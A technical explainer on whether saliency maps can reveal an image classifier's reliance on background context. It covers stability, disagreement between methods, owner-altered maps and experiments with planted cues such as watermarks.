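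Whether an auditor needs to examine several networks depends on the claim. The maps of 29 other networks are no evidence against the map of the one that a hospital uses. Woerl and colleagues think that part of the variation arises because the networks respond to different features, in which case faithful maps should differ. But an auditor does need several networks to support a claim about the training data, such as that these photographs teach classifiers to use water, or a conclusion that must still hold after the developer's next update.

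The auditor can separate real differences between networks from noise in the maps by changing the water and measuring the context effect in each network. If the networks whose maps have high context shares also have large context effects, the maps reflect what the networks learned. The variation comes from the maps if the shares range from 20% to 80% while the effects are all similar. Averaging the maps of 50 networks increases the signal-to-noise ratio about sevenfold, but the average describes the group rather than any single network. If half the networks use the duck's bill and half use the water, the average map shows both, even if no network uses both.

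### What smoothing changes

SmoothGrad makes the gradient map more stable by construction. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad maps have a Lipschitz constant that rises with the network's steepest gradient and falls as the noise level $\sigma$ rises. Dombrowski and colleagues got similar maps from a single backward pass by replacing ReLU with softplus in a copy of the network. Lowering the softplus parameter $\beta$ recovered the original maps of their manipulated photographs. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still target the smoothed method, but with less success.

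More stable need not mean less faithful. Yeh and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by comparing the change that a map predicts with the change that occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top M(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is what the user removes from the image. Averaging maps over a neighbourhood provably can reduce this error under certain conditions, and it usually did in experiments.

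If $I$ is the water, $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the context effect, so the opening example can test how well each map predicts it. The gradient at (1.00, 0.99) correctly predicts no effect. At (0.99, 1.00) it predicts an effect of 1.00 where the true one is 0.01, a squared error of 0.98. SmoothGrad's squared errors at the two points are 0.22 and 0.27. Smoothing halves the average error, from 0.49 to 0.24, but makes the map worse for the photograph on which the gradient was right. Sarpong and Commey describe the real tension as being between faithfulness at one image and faithfulness on average over its neighbourhood.

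Whether to smooth a saliency map depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a network that responds to both the object and background noise, where the relevant noise varies from image to image. Someone tracing a fault in the network would want the map to include the noise, while someone using the network to learn about birds would want only the stable part. An audit for context reliance is closer to tracing a fault, so the auditor should keep the unsmoothed map as well.

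### Training for stable maps

Developers can also change the network. In adversarial training, they train it on images that they have altered slightly to cause errors, so that it learns to keep its predictions constant around each photograph. Researchers noticed early on that such networks have clearer gradient maps. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, traced this to alignment, a measure of how closely the gradient resembles the image itself. For a linear classifier $w^\top x$ with two classes, the distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label is

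$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|}$$

which grows as $w$ and $x$ point in more similar directions. On ImageNet too, networks that were harder to fool had higher median alignment. Like an edge map, a map that resembles the photograph will look sensible whatever the classifier relies on.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training stabilises maps in one respect and destabilises them in another. They compared normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that blurs the network's inner feature maps. Under input noise that left the prediction unchanged, the maps of adversarially trained networks stayed more alike, and blurring improved this further. Relative output stability got worse with adversarial training on all three datasets, and blurring recovered only part of the loss for most combinations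 of dataset and method. The results for Imagenette show the cost:

| Training | Accuracy | Relative output stability, gradient (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.3% | 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 2.77 |

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points.

In a study with 65 graduate students, the maps from adversarial training with blurring got the highest ratings for trust and sufficiency. One reason participants gave was that these maps matched the object better. For an audit of context reliance, that standard is just as poor as the visual coherence that Smilkov and colleagues looked for.

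A map of the retrained network, like a map of Bhalla and colleagues' adapted classifier, is not evidence about the original. A developer who plans to deploy the retrained network needs to measure its context effects from scratch.

### Maps that the model's owner has altered

An owner who can train a classifier to produce stable maps can also train it to produce maps that look harmless. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that this is possible in general. Real photographs fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. An owner can keep the classifier's output the same everywhere on this surface and freely choose the output's slope in directions that lead away from the surface. The gradient includes those directions, so the map can change completely while every real photograph keeps the same score.

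A toy classifier shows how. Suppose that in all real photographs two neighbouring pixels of the pond have the same value, $c_1 = c_2$, and so do two pixels of the duck, $d_1 = d_2$. Compare

$$f = \tfrac12(c_1 + c_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g = \tfrac12(c_1 + c_2) + 10(d_1 - d_2)$$

The added term is zero on every photograph, so both classifiers rely entirely on the pond. But the gradient's context share is 100% for $f$ and 1/21, or about 5%, for $g$.

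None of the checks so far would expose $g$. Its gradient is the same for every image, so its map is perfectly stable. The map comes from the weights, so it changes when an auditor randomises them. It also falls on the duck, where readers would expect it, and so would reassure them. In this crude example, adding independent noise of 0.01 to each pixel does expose $g$, because it moves the score by about 0.14 for $g$ and 0.007 for $f$. A more careful owner could presumably make $g$ harder to detect.

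Maps supplied by the owner are therefore weak evidence in an outside audit, even if the owner computed them correctly. Auditors who compute the maps themselves face the same problem, because the owner can alter the classifier. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP are also vulnerable because they run the classifier on images with grey or missing regions, and the owner can control its outputs on those images without changing its outputs on real photographs.

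The owner has much less freedom with realistic images. If the auditor replaces the pond with a meadow and the result still looks like a photograph, $g$ gives exactly the same score as $f$, so the full context effect appears. To hide it, the owner would have to change how the classifier treats real ducks in real meadows, which would remove the reliance, or make the classifier recognise the auditor's images and treat them differently. The auditor should therefore choose the test images, keep them from the owner until the test, and confirm that the classifier under test is the one in use.

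## Disagreement between saliency methods

The randomisation and stability tests examine one saliency method at a time. People usually run several methods, and the maps often conflict. For the same photograph and classifier, one map may show most of the saliency on the duck while another shows most of it on the water.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Most said two methods disagreed if they picked different top features, gave them different signs or ranked them differently. Hardly anyone was concerned about differences in the raw values, which 24 of the 25 considered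 not directly comparable across methods. The same caution applies to the context share, because it is a ratio of raw values, and dividing them cancels the units without removing differences in what the values mean.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. To see how the measures differ, suppose a photograph has five regions: duck, water, reeds, sky and signature. One saliency method scores them (5, 4, −2, 1, 0.5) and another scores them (5, 6, 3, −1, 0.5). The top $k$ regions are the $k$ regions with the largest absolute scores, and here $k = 3$.

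| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Fraction of the top $k$ that the maps have in common | 1.00 |
| Sign agreement | Fraction in common and with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Fraction in common and in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Fraction in common with the same sign and position | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features, here all five | 0.90 |
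| Pairwise rank agreement | Fraction of pairs of chosen features that both maps put in the same order | 0.90 |

Whether these two maps agree depends on the measure. Both place most of the saliency on the context (60% and 68%), so an auditor can cite both for that claim, but only one of them supports the claim that the water matters more than the duck.

The image experiments used ResNet-18 and 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC, in which people have outlined the objects. The researchers used these outlines as the regions for LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP. The two methods agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.898, feature agreement of 0.954 and signed rank agreement of 0.819. They compared gradient methods pixel by pixel. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

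Some of the high agreement is expected, because KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model as LIME and differs mainly in how it weights the altered images. The outlines also tend to divide a photograph into only a few regions, and with two regions, even random rankings agree half the time.

Two saliency maps can both be correct even when the correlation between them is near zero. Take a linear classifier with four pixels and weights (1, 1, −1, −1), and a photograph that differs from the baseline by (1, −1, 1, −1). SmoothGrad returns the weights. Integrated Gradients multiplies the weights by the differences and returns (1, −1, −1, 1). Both maps are correct, but their correlation is 0. Their absolute values are identical, so they give the same context share whichever pixels count as context.

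### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations that mostly conflicted, and asked which they would rely on. The explanations were for a network that predicts risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, so the results may not carry over to images. Participants preferred KernelSHAP in 67% of disagreements and gradient times input in 7%. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper (33%) and that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition (32%). In an audit, choosing by intuition risks the confirmation bias that Adebayo and colleagues warned about.

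Of 19 participants who described their daily work, 14 had encountered such disagreements. Of those 14, 50% relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve the conflict, and 14% suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described either arbitrary heuristics or no solution, therefore represents about 12 people.

### Causes of disagreement

A classifier simple enough for every map to be exact can separate most of the causes. Suppose it names bird species from the bird $b$, the bright water $w_1$ and the dark water $w_2$, all equal to 1 in the photograph:

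$$S_{mallard} = 3b + 3w_1 - 2w_2$$
$$S_{pheasant} = 2b - 3w_1 + 2w_2$$
$$S_{teal} = 2b + 3w_1 - 2w_2$$

The scores are 4, 1 and 3, and the highest is for mallard, so the label is "mallard". With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and gradient times input all produce the same map for the mallard score, (3, 3, −2). The context share still depends on what the auditor explains and how.

| Output explained | Other choices | Context share |
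|---|---|---|
| Mallard score | Water as one region, zero baseline | 25% |
| Mallard score | Bright and dark water scored separately | 63% |
| Mallard score | Scored separately, negative values discarded | 50% |
| Mallard score | Water as one region, baseline with the water already present | 0% |
| Mallard score minus pheasant score | Water as one region, zero baseline | 67% |
| Mallard score minus teal score | Water as one region, zero baseline | 0% |

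The choices of granularity and sign affect only how the result is summarized. Removing all the water lowers the mallard score by 1, whichever of the first three rows the auditor reports. The choice of output changes which effect is measured. Without the water, the mallard's lead over the pheasant shrinks from 3 to 1 while its lead over the teal stays at 1, so the 67% and the 0% are both correct for their respective comparisons.

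Explaining a probability also brings in the other classes. If $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$, then

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k$$

so a map of the mallard's log probability compares the mallard with a weighted average of all three species. Gradient times input then gives the water, as one region, a share of 19%.

Methods that sample can disagree because of estimation noise alone. Let $r_a$ be the correlation between two independent runs of one method, $r_b$ the same for another, and $r$ the correlation between their noise-free maps. If the noise is independent, the correlation to expect between single runs is

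$$r_{ab} \approx r\sqrt{r_a r_b}$$

If repeated runs of each method produce maps that correlate at only 0.6, maps from the two methods will correlate at about 0.6 even when their noise-free maps are identical. Noise probably doesn't explain the correlation of 0.001 that Krishna and colleagues found, since they used 400 steps for Integrated Gradients and 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, more than the original papers recommend.

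Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output at the same granularity.
2. Compare their baselines and their rules for missing regions.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not accounted for it.

Their reporting checklist also asks for the treatment of signs and any rescaling, which an auditor should compare in the first step.

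Sarpong and Commey go further, claiming that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, path and rule for missing features. This is too strict. In their own example of $f = x_1 x_2$, the water's score under Integrated Gradients rises from 1/2 to 1 when only the bird's baseline changes. If the bird and the water contributed separately, the bird's baseline could not affect the water's score. The disagreement therefore proves that the two interact in the classifier, which an auditor of context reliance would want to know.

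### Maps that barely differ between classes

People often want to know why a classifier chose one label over another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and questions about a whole group, such as "Why dog?". For the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the map for the difference between two scores equals the difference between their signed maps, with the same baseline where one is used. With Grad-CAM, the subtraction has to come before the final ReLU.

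Elisha and colleagues adapted common saliency methods to explain why a classifier chose one class over the runner-up. They scored each method by blacking out the parts of the image it marked as evidence for the runner-up and measuring how far the predicted class stayed ahead. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 22.6 and Integrated Gradients 13.5. But a map can score well just by avoiding the evidence for the predicted class, so a high score doesn't mean that the map highlights what separates the two classes.

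Ordinary saliency maps often fail to distinguish between a network's top two classes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, computed maps for the two highest-scoring classes of each photograph and measured what share of the top 5% of pixels the maps had in common. They used up to 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network and tested whether the median overlap was below 50%. This is a lenient standard, since unrelated maps would share about 5%. Grad-CAM met it on DenseNet-201 but not on ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt. When they used the normalisation layer after the last convolutional layer instead of the convolutional layer itself, Grad-CAM and three related methods failed on DenseNet-201 too.

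Similar classes share evidence, so a large overlap between their maps is not necessarily an error, but it can hide what decided the label. Suppose the mallard score is $10b + 5w$ and the pheasant score is $10b + 4w$, where $b$ stands for the bird, $w$ for the water, and $b = w = 1$. The context shares are 33% and 29%, and both maps correctly rank the bird first. The difference between the scores is $w$, so the water alone puts the mallard ahead. This is hard to see from the two heatmaps, especially after the software has scaled each to its own maximum.

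The method that Williamson and colleagues propose, also called CASE, removes the part of a class's gradient that it shares with the classes the network most often confuses with it. If $\gamma$ is the gradient for the class and $\bar\gamma$ the average gradient for the confused classes, it keeps

$$\gamma^\perp = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

For the mallard and the pheasant, this leaves (−0.34, 0.86). The ReLU then sets the negative value to zero, so only the water remains. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. Removing the pixels CASE ranked highest lowered the networks' confidence about as much as removing Grad-CAM's top pixels, with no significant difference on any network.

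### A stability ranking that reverses

The choice of saliency method can also change which network looks more trustworthy. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. They compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, using the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. After fine-tuning, each network had an AUC above 0.99, where 1 means perfect separation of the classes.

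The maps came from two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by that cell's gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives the whole feature map one weight. The researchers scaled each map to between 0 and 1, kept the area above 0.2, and computed the IoU between the before and after areas. They also reported the correlation between the full maps.

| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
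|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps by IoU under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone who claims a network's explanations are stable should name the saliency method.

The claim should probably name the measure as well, because ranking the three networks by correlation gives exactly the opposite order from ranking them by IoU, under both methods. One possible reason is that larger areas overlap more by chance, which raises their IoU. If two unrelated areas each cover a fraction $p$ of the image, their IoU is about $p/(2 - p)$, which reaches 0.78 when $p$ is 0.875. A threshold as low as 0.2 can easily produce areas that large.

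The experiment is also limited because two relatives of Grad-CAM cannot represent all saliency methods. The networks also changed between the two measurements, so low overlap is not in itself a fault. At the first measurement, only the newly added top layers had been trained on X-rays, and fine-tuning then changed deeper layers.

Elangovan and Ting recommend that, when explanations matter, developers prefer networks like DenseNet201, whose IoU hardly varied between saliency methods. Their evidence doesn't support this, because they did not measure whether any of the maps were faithful. Their advice to test at least two methods with different mathematical foundations is easier to defend.

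### Whether disagreement is harmless

Some researchers regard disagreement as harmless because the methods compute different quantities. The linear examples above support this premise, which Elangovan and Ting partly accept. They reply that, if so, a result from one method supports a claim only about the quantity that method computes.

Disagreement between saliency methods is harmful if the auditor decides which quantity the claim needs only after seeing the maps. In the species example, defensible choices give context shares from 0% to 67% for one photograph, so the auditor could pick one to support almost any conclusion. If two maps imply different values for the same context effect, at least one is misleading.

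People can also get conflicting maps without meaning to change the question. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) tested occlusion on a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They varied the size, shape and overlap of the patches and tried five ways of filling them, including the lowest value in the image, the average of the background and a shuffle of the patch's own pixels. Some settings gave contradictory maps, in which the same region supported the prediction under one setting and counted against it under another. No fill is neutral here, because radar values have a physical meaning. Calm water looks dark in radar images, for example, so a patch filled with the lowest value may look like more flood. Someone who enlarges the patches to save computing time still wants to know which regions matter, so they can't explain away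 a conflicting map by saying that it answers a different question.

### Why agreement can mislead

According to Schlegel and Hänsch, Krishna and colleagues warn in the journal version of their study that explanations can agree closely and still all be wrong. This can happen with class activation maps, because Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM all give each feature map a single weight, although they calculate it differently. If a network has one feature map with two equally active cells, one on the duck and one on the water, each method gives both cells the same saliency, whatever positive weight it calculates. All three methods then report a context share of 50%, even if later layers use only the duck's cell and the context effect is zero.

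This also happens in a trained network. In the modified VGG that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, only HiResCAM left the blind strip blank. The other five methods highlighted it, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. Averaging the maps wouldn't help either, because they have no negative values to cancel the false saliency.

Some methods agree because they are mathematically the same. KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values if it evaluates every combination of regions. One version of LRP reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms. Agreement between such methods confirms that the software works but provides no additional evidence about the classifier.

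How much a second map adds depends on whether the methods fail on the same images. Suppose that an auditor gives context reliance a 10% chance beforehand, and that each method highlights the water in 90% of cases where the classifier relies on it and in 20% where it does not. One map that highlights the water raises the probability to 33%. A second raises it to 69% if the methods' errors are independent, but leaves it at 33% if they always err together. (The rates here are invented; real ones have to come from experiments with planted cues.)

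Averaging has the same limitation. If the errors of $K$ maps have mean zero, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the error of the average map has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{K}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging five methods reduces the variance to 60% of its original value, and adding more methods can't reduce it below half. Any bias that all the methods share remains in full. An average can also mix incompatible quantities. For example, the shares for the mallard are 67% against the pheasant and 0% against the teal, and their average of about 33% describes neither comparison.

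Developers can also train a network so that saliency methods agree on it. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, the fraction of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the objective, rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, the training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The experiments used only tabular data. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable, and high agreement in a network trained this way partly reflects the training objective.

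It makes sense to combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as HiResCAM and occlusion, and to examine the regions where they differ. If Grad-CAM highlights the pond and HiResCAM does not, the cause is probably Grad-CAM's use of a single weight per feature map, and the auditor can check by replacing the pond and rerunning the classifier.

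## Experiments with planted cues, where the reliance is known

Researchers test saliency maps by planting a cue in the training images, such as a watermark that appears only on waterbirds, and checking whether the maps highlight it. They can't use ordinary classifiers to measure how often the maps mislead auditors, because nobody knows for certain what those classifiers rely on. A planted cue provides a known answer only if the trained network uses it, which is hard to guarantee.

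### Making sure that the network uses the cue

A network trained on watermarked waterbirds may still recognise the birds and ignore the watermark. A map that left the watermark blank would then be correct, but researchers who assumed the network used the watermark would count the map as a failure. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to earlier experiments. In one from 2020, Adebayo and three colleagues used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal, and expected a correct map to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures could be highly accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. Even when the dog is cut out of the picture, the shape of the hole left in the background reveals which animal was there.

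Their own experiments randomise the labels. Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise switches to the other one, and the researchers then plant the cue according to the new label. Without the cue, no classifier can expect to be right more than a fraction $p^* = \max(r, 1 - r)$ of the time. With $r = 0.5$, the birds are useless and only the cue predicts the label. A classifier that ignores the cue could still do well on a finite test set by luck, but the probability that it gets at least a fraction $p$ of $N$ images right is at most

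$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1 - p^*)^{N-n}$$

For 200 test images and 95% accuracy, this is about $10^{-44}$.

The absence of a cue can also be evidence. If waterbirds have a watermark at the top and landbirds have one at the bottom, an empty top edge indicates a landbird. Zhou and colleagues therefore add up the saliency over a region covering every place the cue could appear in either class. For a nearly perfect network, they expect about 100% of the saliency to fall in that region.

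This is too strict for some cues. Suppose the cue darkens the centre of the photograph by 0.3. If the scene has brightness $b$, the edge measures $b$ and the centre $b - 0.3t$, where $t$ is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is not. The classifier

$$f = x_{edge} - x_{centre} = 0.3t$$

detects the cue perfectly, and half of its gradient map falls on the edge, outside the region. The edge is a suppressor variable, like the sky in the earlier example of pale and dark birds. Randomising the labels guarantees that an accurate network uses the region but not that it uses nothing else. The problem is probably smaller for watermarks, which a network can recognise without comparing them with the rest of the image.

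### How much of the saliency reaches the cue

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on two easily confused bird species, such as two kinds of tern. They gave the images of one class a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted hues, a stripe of noise, or a small watermark at a random place within a rectangle. The main comparison tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy.

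No method consistently put close to 100% of the saliency on the region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% on a region that covered 40% of the image. Average saliency per pixel was about 3.3 times higher inside the region than outside, so the maps contained information about the cue. But almost a third of the saliency fell on parts of the photograph that had no association with the label.

A network has to rely on the cue more as its accuracy improves during training, but saliency on the cue rose steadily only for SHAP with watermarks. For other combinations of saliency method and cue, including those with blur and hue shifts, the rise was slight or noisy. In another 100 runs, the researchers varied how visible each cue was, for example by changing the watermark's font size. SHAP put more saliency on larger watermarks, and the other combinations showed no consistent trend. This is unhelpful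 to an auditor, who can most easily find the more visible cues without a map.

A further 120 networks had labels that the birds still partly predicted, with $r$ between 0.5 and 1. Here the researchers used Shapley values to divide the credit for accuracy between the cue and the rest of the image. A perfect network has an accuracy of 0.5 with no information, 1 with the cue and at most $r$ with the rest of the image, so the cue's share of the credit is at least

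$$1.5 - r$$

For $r = 0.8$, that is 70%. SHAP maps followed the expected decline as $r$ rose only for watermarks. This result is weaker evidence against SHAP than the main experiment, because the bound divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas SHAP divides up the score of one image.

### Cues that are missing from the photograph

The maps were often better at identifying the watermark when its presence determined the label than when its absence did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and defaults to the other class when there is none. In that case, there are no obvious pixels for a saliency map to highlight.

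Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, show how a saliency map can mislead. They added a red square to the corner of training photographs of sheep, but not of cows. The trained network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. When they applied Grad-CAM to one of these errors, it mainly highlighted the sheep. An auditor would probably conclude that the network had used the right part of the image and had merely confused two similar animals.

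They found the square by examining training images instead. For a training image $z$ and a test image $z'$, they calculated

$$S(z, z') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\ \nabla_\theta L(z')\big)$$

where $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of the training error with respect to the network's weights. A high value means that a training step on one image would also reduce the error on the other. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels then gives a map of that image. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the maps highlighted the square. An outside auditor can use this method only with access to the training data.

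### Comparing reliant and clean networks

To measure false alarms, researchers need networks that ignore the watermark as well as networks that rely on it. If every network relied on it, a method that highlighted every watermark would do well. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained both kinds of network on X-rays of children's hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to images of one class, $j$.

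Instead of randomising the labels, they checked each network's behaviour afterwards. If $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted label and $x^{+}$ is the same image with the cue added, the spurious score is

$$P\big(\hat y(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

The score is the fraction of images that the network reclassifies as class $j$ when the cue is added, so it measures a context effect directly. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as reliant. Clean networks had to score below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

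Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps by SSIM, using these measures:

- The detection measure compares a reliant network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map, which highlights only the cue.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a reliant network's map with a clean network's map on an image without the cue. If they are very similar, an auditor who has only such images gets no warning.
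- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on an image with the cue. A variant compares the clean network's map with the ideal map for a reliant one.

The table gives the similarity to the ideal map when the cue was a tag. A useful method should have high values for networks that rely on the tag and low values for clean ones.

| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
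|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds, reliant | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, clean | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, reliant | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, clean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee arthritis, reliant | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee arthritis, clean | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

On dog breeds, the clean network's gradient maps looked more like evidence of reliance than the reliant network's. The methods separated the networks better on bone age, where the gap for Integrated Gradients was 0.21. Guided backpropagation had the highest values for both kinds of network, so it detected the tag best but also produced the strongest false alarms.

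Only one of the two networks relied on the tag, so adding it to an image should have made their maps less alike. With the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the maps instead became more alike in all three tasks. For dog breeds, the similarity of the gradient maps rose from 0.42 to 0.59.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. For the same three methods they lay between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps did differ between reliant and clean networks. But Woerl and colleagues found that retraining alone changes maps considerably, so an auditor cannot treat a difference of this size as a warning without knowing how similar the maps of two clean networks are.

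Blur was much harder to detect. The similarity between a reliant network's map and the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 for every method and task. This matters for audits of context reliance because a blurred background covers a large area and has no outline of its own, which makes it more like natural context than a tag is.

### How people judged the networks

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one about possible spurious cues.

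Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influence function results, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean network, uninformed | Clean network, informed | Reliant network, uninformed | Reliant network, informed |
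|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants did not clearly reject the reliant network, whichever explanation they saw. SmoothGrad maps did make them more hesitant, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3, which the paper marks as a significant difference. Telling participants about possible cues did not lower the rating further. Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the reliant network. This may be because TCAV scores each concept separately, so someone who already suspects a tag can look up its score.

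The study may underestimate what professional auditors can do, since 99 of the 200 participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning. But the participants judged only one classifier with a planted cue, which is a simpler task than a real audit.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from these results that saliency maps can confirm that a classifier relies on a visible cue if the auditor already suspects that cue. The auditor has to compute the maps on images that contain the cue, for the class associated with it.

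### A watermark that carried no information

Clark and colleagues tested more directly whether saliency on a watermark depends on what the network learned about it. In one training set, the watermark was on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In another, it was on half of each, and a third set had no watermarks. They then compared saliency maps of the same test images with and without a watermark.

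The networks differed as intended. Those trained on the uneven set had an AUC of 0.92 on similarly uneven test images but only 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced set stayed at about 0.89 whichever test images were used.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. For each of the five saliency methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the area-corrected saliency on the watermark, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. For test images without a watermark, the area-corrected saliency was close to 1, the value for evenly spread saliency, even in networks that could have used the missing watermark as evidence for "cat".

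Some of the saliency in the other networks may be justified. The AUC of networks that had never seen a watermark fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so the watermark affected their output. Networks trained on the balanced set may have used the watermark as a suppressor, to subtract its brightness from the fur beneath. These maps would then correctly indicate some context effect, but an auditor who took them as evidence of a learned shortcut would be wrong.

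Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as a well-known earlier demonstration, in which LRP showed that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. They don't dispute that the classifier used the watermark, but their results suggest that LRP might have highlighted it even if the classifier hadn't.

### More favourable results

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more positive conclusion. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. They mainly measured the fraction of the cue's pixels that were in the top 10% by saliency. They also checked whether the map changed when they removed the cue.

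SHAP and Attri-Net did best. Attri-Net is a classifier that generates a map for each disease and predicts from that map, so it replaces the network instead of explaining an existing one. SHAP was extremely good at finding tags but weak on bright lines. The researchers attribute this to the image regions SHAP uses, which are more likely to cover a small tag completely. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained the cue.

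The measure included only images whose predicted label changed when the researchers added or removed the cue, so the cue matters for every image in the test, even when the network was trained without cues. Sun and colleagues say that an ideal method should score 0 for such networks, but saliency on the cue would be correct for these images. The result for guided backpropagation is therefore weaker evidence of false alarms than it appears.

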